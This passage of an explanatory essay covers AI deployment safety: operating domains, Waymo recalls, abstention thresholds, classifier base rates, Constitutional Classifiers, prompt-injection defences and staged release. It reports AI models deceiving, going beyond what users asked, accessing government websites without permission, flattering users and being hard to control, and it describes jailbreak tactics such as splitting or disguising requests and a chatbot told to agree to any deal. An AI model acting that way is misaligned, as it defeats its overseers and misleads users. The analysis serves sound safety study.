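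An operational design domain can either exclude or include the conditions it does not list. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) calls the first approach restrictive and the second permissive, and explains that a format from the standards body ASAM allows both. Waymo's map is restrictive because any street not on it is out of bounds. Its weather rule is closer to permissive because it names snow and ice and allows "other conditions". A permissive rule is shorter and more convenient, but it admits every hazard that nobody thought of.

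Even a careful list only approximates the real conditions, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) points out, so the system also needs a monitor to detect when it has left its domain. The monitor can be wrong too. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives a sample requirement for a module that checks whether a car is still inside its permitted area. The module must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours of driving. If it checks once a second, it makes 36,000 checks in ten hours, and 99% accuracy alone would allow 360 errors. Even under the stricter limit of one, a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drove ten hours a day could make 4,000 errors a day. The dangerous errors are those in which the module fails to detect that the car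 is about to leave the area.

Even a perfect monitor would not address hazards inside the domain. Waymo's domain included freeways, and the statement made no exception for those with roadworks. In the autumn of 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the incidents at the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions.

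Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets as well. It had now halted freeway rides in California twice that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 30 November, it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

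### The school bus recall

An earlier recall shows in more detail how a system can fail inside its domain. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo gave its account of what went wrong in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

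Waymo's cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

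Keeping out of a bus's way is a reasonable aim for a car, but stopping for children is essential, and the software did not reliably put stopping first. STPA is used to find this kind of unsafe interaction. The conditions in Waymo's domain statement would not have revealed it, because the only relevant change was to the software, not the domain.

The first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the correction. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

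NHTSA recorded in its file on an earlier incident that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 100,000-mile road test would have had only about an 8% chance of producing a citation. The real rate of illegal passes must have been higher, since citations cover only passes that an officer or camera records, but the figure shows how hard it is to find such a fault through road testing. A simulation with many school buses would have been a much better test.

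The correction did not end the problem. The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest only days before, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district again asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads on school-day mornings and afternoons. That would have narrowed the operating domain by time of day and worked whatever the cause of the fault, but Waymo would have lost some of its busiest hours.

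On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). If so, its later changes may have worked, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The inquiry does not establish that the original correction failed, because at least one of the later incidents had another cause and others may have too.

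### Abstention

On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The software sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator.

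The car had abstained. A system abstains when it declines to answer or act, or passes the case to someone else. Abstaining narrows the operating domain case by case, since the system turns down inputs that its designers could not exclude in advance. C. K. Chow worked out when a system should abstain in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition.

Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1, and an abstention cost *d*, a number between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the probability that the system's best answer is correct. If the system answers, the expected cost is the chance of being wrong, 1 − *p*. If it abstains, the cost is *d*. Answering is therefore the better choice when 1 − *p* is no greater than *d*, or in other words when

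*p* ≥ 1 − *d*.

Suppose the city decides that wrong advice about benefits is ten times as bad as sending a resident to staff. Then *d* is 0.1, and the chatbot should answer only when its best answer is at least 90% likely to be right. If an abstention is as bad as an error, *d* is 1 and the threshold falls to zero, so the system should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests of language models work this way. These tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so they reward developers whose models guess.

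The penalty for abstaining, *d*, has to include the mistakes of whoever takes over. If a remote worker gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and the delay adds 0.01, then *d* is 0.06 and the car should act for itself whenever it has at least a 94% chance of being right. The penalty can also change suddenly. When a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that the replies came late, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A threshold that suits one car waiting for help may therefore be wrong when hundreds are waiting.

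Chow's rule is mathematically correct, but it requires the true value of *p*, and a real system has only an estimate. If the chatbot's confidence is 95% on a type of question it gets right 60% of the time, it will clear the 90% threshold and answer. The expected loss is then 0.4, four times the loss from abstaining. Developers can test for this overconfidence on questions like those in the training data and adjust the confidence figures to match the results, but they have no such results for unfamiliar questions.

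The way many models calculate confidence makes this worse. A model that sorts inputs into two categories produces a score for each and turns the scores into probabilities. With scores of 2 and 0, the usual formula, *e*² / (*e*² + *e*⁰), gives the first category 88%. If another input has the same pattern but values twice as large, beyond anything in the training data, a simple model's scores double to 4 and 0, and its confidence rises to 98%. The model is more confident about a less familiar input because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network becomes highly confident when inputs move far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

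Ordinary inputs can also cause errors when they differ from the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several methods of estimating confidence and found that all of them got worse as the test data moved away from the training data. Some methods, particularly training several models and averaging their outputs, held up much better than others.

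One remedy is to add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs and have the system abstain whenever the detector flags one. But *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* leaves out detectors that learn from data, since each would need its own training, safety case and operating domain. Simple rules are cruder but avoid this problem. The city could have its chatbot abstain whenever the search of the city's pages finds no relevant passage, however confident the model is.

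### Classifiers and the base rate

A safeguard classifier is a second model that reads requests, answers or both, and scores how likely they are to be harmful. The system blocks anything above a chosen score. If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests blocked will be harmless, even with a very accurate classifier.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

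| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

The system blocks about 5,095 requests, and only 95 of those blocks, or 1.9%, are correct. A developer who closed the account behind every blocked request would punish more than 50 innocent users for each guilty one. Blocking only the request is still worthwhile if stopping one harmful answer matters more than refusing about 53 harmless requests. That is easily true of help with a chemical weapon, but probably not of a rude joke.

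A second classifier improves the result with little extra computation, because it reads only the 5,095 requests that the first one flagged. If it confirms 98% of the harmful requests and clears 98% of the harmless ones, the system blocks 93 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the blocks are correct. This assumes that the second classifier does not repeat the first one's mistakes, which is optimistic if both learned from similar data.

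The five harmful requests that got through are harder to deal with, because an attacker can try again. If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of passing, 14 attempts give a better than even chance that at least one will pass. A developer can reduce this risk by watching for repeated blocks from one account, though the attacker can open other accounts.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed tests of such a system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks requests and another that checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution, and had language models generate training examples from it. They also used large collections of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When the threats change, they can edit the list and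 generate new examples.

The prototype was designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to outsiders who could use one technique to get detailed answers to ten questions about dangerous weapons. Nobody succeeded, though 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying. However, the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests.

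The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 attack prompts generated by a language model. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try for a week to get this version to answer eight questions it was meant to block. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% therefore measures how the system does against a fixed set of attacks. People who could watch its responses and adapt did better, though it took them days.

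*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the successor. The new classifier reads answers together with the conversation around them. The earlier output classifier read only the answers, which attackers could exploit. To save compute, a light classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a more compute-intensive one. The system also uses linear probes, which need very little compute because they are simple calculations on the numbers inside the main model as it runs.

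These changes made the system 40 times cheaper to run than a version that used the full conversation classifier on everything. The revised system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. That is a demanding definition of success for the attacker, and a technique that fell short of it by working on only five of the questions could still do a great deal of harm.

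A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 in every million requests. If only 100 in a million were harmful, at most a fifth of those refusals could be correct, even if the classifier caught every harmful request. The base rate still matters at this accuracy, but 500 refusals are much easier to accept than 5,000. A system can also handle a flagged request without refusing it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, reroutes requests on some topics to a weaker model.

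Attackers usually get past a classifier by exploiting the difference between what it reads and what the text means. They can disguise a request or divide it into parts that each look harmless. Classifiers that read more of the conversation make this harder, but an attacker can spread the parts across several conversations or services. Both versions cover only a few very dangerous subjects, where harmless questions are fairly easy to tell from harmful ones. The results provide little evidence of how well a classifier would detect harassment, which often depends on who is speaking to whom.

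### Two chatbots that gave false advice

A classifier for dangerous content would not have prevented the error that Air Canada's chatbot made in November 2022. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline's policy, published on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

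British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for the customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

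The Air Canada ruling matters more for deciding who is responsible for a chatbot's answers than for deciding how to build one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the false answer could have come from a language model or a badly written script. If it came from a script, the case shows a weakness in the strictest kind of restriction, which limits a system to prepared answers. If a prepared answer is wrong, the system repeats it to everyone who asks.

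New York City's MyCity chatbot is better evidence about language models. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions, using Microsoft's AI service and information from more than 2,000 of the city's own web pages. The chatbot had a limited task and approved sources, but in March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that it was telling businesses to break the law. Its answers wrongly stated that New York law allowed employers to take a share of their workers' tips, landlords to turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops to refuse cash.

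These were predictable questions about the chatbot's intended subject, and reporters got the answers without tricks. The mayor, Eric Adams, admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online while the city worked on it, with a warning that it could make mistakes. The warning was of limited use because business owners who needed to ask could not tell which answers were wrong. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut the chatbot down, calling it unusable and putting its cost at around half a million dollars.

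Testing would have caught much of this. Writing a few hundred test questions, including a few on tips, vouchers and cash, and having the city's lawyers check the answers would have cost little compared with the chatbot. Poor preparation was therefore part of the problem, and a better-tested chatbot with the same design would have done less harm.

### General models in narrow jobs

The main objection to these restrictions is that a general language model keeps its other abilities when it is given a narrow job. The city's chatbot may have instructions to discuss only benefits, but the model behind it can also write poems, computer code and insults. The instructions reach the model as text, just as users' messages do. Developers train models to give the instructions priority, which works most of the time but does not guarantee that a model will follow them.

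In December 2023, a visitor to a car dealer's website in Watsonville, California, told its ChatGPT-based sales chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said and to describe each reply as legally binding. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The dealer did not honour the offer. Newer models are harder to redirect with such simple instructions, but a sales chatbot that accepts instructions unrelated to sales still has the same weakness.

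Giving a model approved sources prevents more errors than instructions do, though fewer than vendors have sometimes suggested. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial tools for lawyers that search legal databases before answering. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a database. These were 2024 products, and current ones probably make fewer errors. As with MyCity, good sources reduced the number of mistakes but did not eliminate them.

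The objection applies much less to designs in which ordinary software limits what the model's output can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the system reads, such as an email. In the simplest design, the model only chooses an action from a fixed list and never receives the result, so nothing in the result can influence it.

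Debenedetti and colleagues tested a more flexible version, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails or web pages and extracts the details the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program and checks each step against security rules. Hidden instructions in an email cannot add a step, because the program already exists. With these guarantees, CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of tasks for AI agents, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

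That is a small sacrifice for a strong guarantee, but the guarantee covers only who controls the system's actions, not whether its answers are true. An attacker can still put a false figure in an email, and CaMeL may pass it on. Someone also has to write the security rules, and if they require users to approve too many steps, users will learn to approve without reading.

The city could apply the same idea to false advice. Residents would type questions in their own words, and a language model would match each question to one of the 120 checked answers or refer the resident to staff. Because the model would write nothing that residents see, a user who tried to make it abusive would at worst get a correct answer to a different question. Tay's prepared replies on sensitive subjects worked similarly, but they covered only a few subjects, and the bot wrote freely on everything else.

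The model could still choose the wrong answer, but each answer could have a heading, such as "Housing support for single parents", to help a resident notice that it was not meant for her. She would not have that clue if the model wrote wrong advice in a fluent paragraph specially for her. The design would be less convenient for people in unusual circumstances, because the chatbot would send them to staff more often. How well it works therefore depends on whether the city is willing to pay for enough staff to answer them.

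## Releasing a system in stages

Some failures will appear only in real use, however carefully designers test and restrict a system. Staged release limits how many people encounter those failures. The developer opens the system to successively larger groups and decides before each expansion whether to continue. The usual order is the developer's staff, invited testers, a small share of the public, and then everyone.

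If the city expects its benefits chatbot to receive 5,000 questions a day, its plan might look like this:

| Stage | Users | Questions | Minimum wait | Criterion for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 50 benefits staff | 3,000 | 2 weeks | Fewer than 4% of answers are wrong |
| Invited testers | 300 residents and a few paid attackers | 6,000 | 4 weeks | Fewer than 2% are wrong, and no attacker obtains another resident's data |
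| Small public share | 5% of website visitors, picked at random | 14,000 | 8 weeks | Fewer than 2% are wrong, and complaints are no more common than among other visitors |
| Everyone | All visitors | 5,000 a day | None | Monitoring continues |

The city should write down the criteria before the first stage, because a team that has already seen the results can usually find a reason to call them good enough. It should also wait the full period even if everything looks fine on the third day, because weekend users may ask different questions and some problems come up only when the city makes its monthly payments.

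Someone also needs the power to stop the release. The head of the benefits office, whose staff will have to deal with the residents who got wrong advice, would be a better choice than the manager who promised the mayor a launch date.

### How many uses it takes to see a failure

Suppose a failure has probability *p* at each use and the uses are independent. A single use goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* uses all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

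1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses, this gives:

| Uses | Chance of seeing the failure at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10% |
| 100,000 | about 63% |
| 300,000 | about 95% |

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses would probably not appear in a trial of 10,000 uses, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service with 10 million daily uses.

Releasing a system to a small share of its users first gives the developer more time to react to a failure, because the uses needed to reveal it are spread over a longer period. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, and engineers need two days to trace it and withdraw the system. At 10 million uses a day, about 200 more cases will occur in that time, compared with about two at 1% of the traffic. If Microsoft had opened Tay to 1% of the people who used it, the bot might have sent about one tweet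 a minute instead of 100, and an editor could have read each one before it went out.

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, developers can conclude with 95% confidence that *p*, the probability of failure in each trial, is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the largest *p* that still gives a 5% chance of no failures. When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n*. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not the probability that this particular system is below the limit.

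If none of the 14,000 answers in the city's third stage reveals someone else's personal data, the rule gives an upper bound of about one in 4,700 on the rate of such leaks. At 5,000 questions a day, there could still be up to about one leak a day.

The result is weaker in practice because somebody has to notice each failure. If staff read one answer in ten, the city has checked only 1,400, and the limit rises to about 11 leaks a day. The trials also may not be independent, since 300 residents who each ask 20 questions about their own circumstances cover fewer situations than 6,000 residents who ask one each.

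### Looking at the results too often

A team will want to check the results every evening and move on as soon as they look good. That makes it more likely to approve a bad system, because each check is another opportunity for a good result to occur by chance. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that looking ten times at a test with a 5% false positive rate, and stopping at the first positive result, raises the rate to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that a false positive is certain to come eventually if there is no limit on the number of looks.

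They recommend tests that work like a series of bets and stay valid no matter when the tester stops. In a simple version, the city starts with a score of 1 and bets that the chatbot's error rate is 1% rather than the 4% the chatbot must beat. Each correct answer multiplies the score by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. If the true error rate is 4%, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the team checks.

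The score reaches 20 after 98 correct answers in a row, and each wrong answer adds about 45 to the number of correct ones needed. If the team had fixed the number of answers in advance, 74 correct ones in a row would have been enough. The extra 24 add little work and let the team check the score every day.

Zhou and colleagues designed their own tests to solve a harder problem: finding any sizeable group of inputs that a system handles badly. An average error rate can hide such a group. For example, the chatbot could be wrong 2% of the time overall but 30% of the time for self-employed residents. The tests sometimes needed as few as 20 observations to reach a conclusion. However, Zhou and colleagues show that passing such an audit is evidence of general reliability only if the auditor would eventually have found a weak group if one existed.

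### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

No practical trial is large enough to reveal every failure that could occur in billions of uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes an attempt to predict such failures from tests in which they do not appear.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer to each question instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. They could calculate the probability of a particular output from the model's word probabilities, even when the output was too rare to observe by asking repeatedly.

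They then looked at how the probability for the worst question rises as the set of questions grows. If *p* is that probability in a set of *n* questions, −log(−log *p*) tends to rise linearly with log *n*. The researchers fitted a line to the ten most dangerous questions in a small test and extended it to larger sets.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions. The question at the edge of the worst 1% gets a harmful answer once in 10⁸ tries, and the one at the edge of the worst 0.1% once in 10⁴, so the exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst of 10,000 questions will get a harmful answer once in 10² tries, and the worst of 100,000 once in 10. The developer would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers in the test, but would now expect someone to find a question that produces them one time in ten.

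The main experiments used questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and several models from Anthropic's older Claude 3 and 3.5 families. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were that close. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter most because they make a developer think a release is safe.

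The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. Most of those large misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. Such forecasts are accurate enough to show that a failure is likely to appear at the next stage, but not that a system is safe for everyone.

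The method also assumes that later questions come from the same mix as earlier ones. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adjust their questions after seeing the answers. The largest deployments in their experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular service can receive billions of questions. They think the line would extend that far, but could not check. A developer could check by making a forecast before each stage of the release and comparing it with what happened.

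### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI released a language model called GPT-2 in stages over nine months. GPT-2 could continue a passage of text more coherently than earlier models. OpenAI warned in its announcement that people could use such systems to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than audience size. Anyone could download the smallest version from the first day, while OpenAI held back the larger ones and shared them with selected research partners.

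| 2019 | Version OpenAI released | Similar models from others |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Researchers publish Grover, which writes fake news, but hold back the largest version |
| August | 774 million | Two graduates of Brown University release a copy of the largest GPT-2 |
| September | | Salesforce releases CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters, and the Grover team releases its largest version |
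| November | 1.5 billion | |

Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and discussion of misuse, while its partners studied the model. In its final post, OpenAI said it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that identified about 95% of the largest model's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone.

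Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI said that the small final increase had made it more inclined to release the full model. Each stage should produce measurements like this, but the post does not name a score that would have stopped the release, so it is hard to tell how much the measurement affected the decision.

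*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, argued that staging releases had merit because the time between versions allowed the company to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Critics replied that other people could build the model themselves.

*Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's history based partly on interviews, describes how hard it was to stop others from releasing copies of GPT-2. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the largest version and planned to release it. The work had taken him about 200 hours and around $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google provided free. OpenAI staff talked to him about misuse but did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2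 itself mattered little, but that developers of more dangerous systems would one day need to be able to take their time. Leahy changed his mind and did not release his model, which later turned out to perform much worse than he had thought.

The two Brown graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did release theirs. They too used free computing power from Google, about $500,000 of it, but Gokaslan said that most of it was wasted and that a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. Some companies followed OpenAI's schedule. Hugging Face, which made a chatbot at the time, and AI21, an Israeli company, held back their larger models, although AI21 thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Shevlane concludes that the staged release partly succeeded, delaying public access to a model like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months.

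Opinions on the delay differed. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because the best tools for detecting a model's text were models of the same kind. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the model was too easy to copy for the delay to be useful, but saw value in the precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that the field would need historical examples of how to handle dangerous research and that OpenAI was creating one.

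The evidence favours the critics on whether the staged release directly prevented misuse. A full-sized copy was available from August, and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of misuse by November. Serious misuse might have gone unnoticed, but more likely GPT-2 was not very useful to criminals. Clark's argument is better supported, since the release produced useful measurements and some cooperation between companies.

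GPT-2 also shows why it matters whether a stage can be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but it cannot recall a file that people have downloaded. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model itself. Someone leaked the model 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

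### What OpenAI learned from internal use

In 2026, OpenAI gave its own staff limited use of a model designed to work on a problem by itself for hours or days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model sometimes took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. Those tests had examined shorter tasks, and many of the controls checked one action at a time. A long series of actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved, even if each step looks acceptable.

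OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer periods, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards.

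This is strong evidence that a small first stage can reveal failures that tests miss, because OpenAI found the problems and acted on them before opening the model to more people. The evidence that the remedy works is weaker, because OpenAI designed the safeguards with the original incidents in mind and then tried them on a small set of the same situations. Two months later, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned more generally that training a model to do better on tests that revealed a problem may not remove the cause. His comment appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

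### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to a small group of organisations. The government was worried about the model's ability to find weaknesses in software and had recently made Anthropic suspend its Fable and Mythos models. The Stack, a technology news site, cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with the company, and that OpenAI set general release for 9 July.

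OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview would test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. Twenty trusted organisations can answer the second question well, because a security company will soon notice if the system keeps blocking its work. But even if each partner sent 50,000 requests and no misuse got through, the rule of three would show only that failures were rarer than three in a million among requests like theirs, and criminals send different requests.

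OpenAI relied on other methods to find out how criminals might use the model. It used over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks and hired outside experts to attack the system. That was sensible, but it means the attack testing showed more than the preview did about how the safeguards would withstand misuse. The announcement also gives no figure that the preview had to reach before general release.

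OpenAI objected to the government's role and said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders. When GPT-5.6 became generally available, the company added that the model was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks, so early access would give defenders a head start that might not last. This is a serious argument against long waits for security tools, but it depends on defenders installing their fixes before attackers catch up. A small preview for the defenders of important networks can also provide much of the benefit without opening the model to everyone.

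### GPT-6.1 Astra and the models that stay inside

OpenAI planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as a delay and adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. The previous week, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

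The decision shows that a developer can stop a release a few weeks before the planned date, even of a model expected to be a major improvement. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI chose the right threshold for stopping. Barez welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI did not stop releasing models of that generation, since its *Deployment safety* page lists safety documentation for one called GPT-6.1 Terra.

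Two months later, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, said these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

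The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these views are among thousands of employees. But both companies' replies were consistent with the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. If the sources are right, some models may never get past the first stage. Staged release plans should allow for that, but most are written as if the system will eventually reach everyone.

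### Early users are unlike later ones

The arithmetic of staged release works only if early uses resemble later ones, but early users are often unusually friendly. The city's staff know the benefit rules and phrase their questions well, and the invited residents have volunteered to help. A group of 300 is unlikely to include anyone who would enjoy breaking the chatbot, and even such a person would have little reason to attack a trial without an audience. An attacker who finds a useful trick during the trial may keep it secret until the system has more users.

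Choosing the public group at random solves part of this problem. If a million people will eventually use a service, and one in 10,000 of them would enjoy breaking it, a random 1% has about a 63% chance of including at least one of these attackers. It also includes people who write poor English or use old phones, who rarely volunteer for trials. To address the rest of the problem, developers can pay people to attack the system, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Payment gives testers a motive, but it may not be the same as that of message board users who want an audience.

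Some failures also depend on how many people or agents use a system at once. Baronchelli and his colleagues have found that testing AI agents one at a time does not always predict how they behave in a group, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. For such failures, *p* varies with scale, and may be zero in a trial with 100 agents but large in a service with a million. Waymo's queue of requests during the San Francisco power cut was a similar problem, because requests from a few cars would not have overloaded the remote staff. Simulating a full load before each step can reveal some of these failures without exposing the public to them.

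### Harms that take longer than the wait

A resident who gets wrong advice in the chatbot's third stage might not discover it until she falls behind on her rent four months later. By the time she complained, the eight-week wait would be over and everyone would already be using the system. Short trials can also make a harmful change look good, as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users. Users may enjoy flattery during a week-long trial even if it would harm them over a year.

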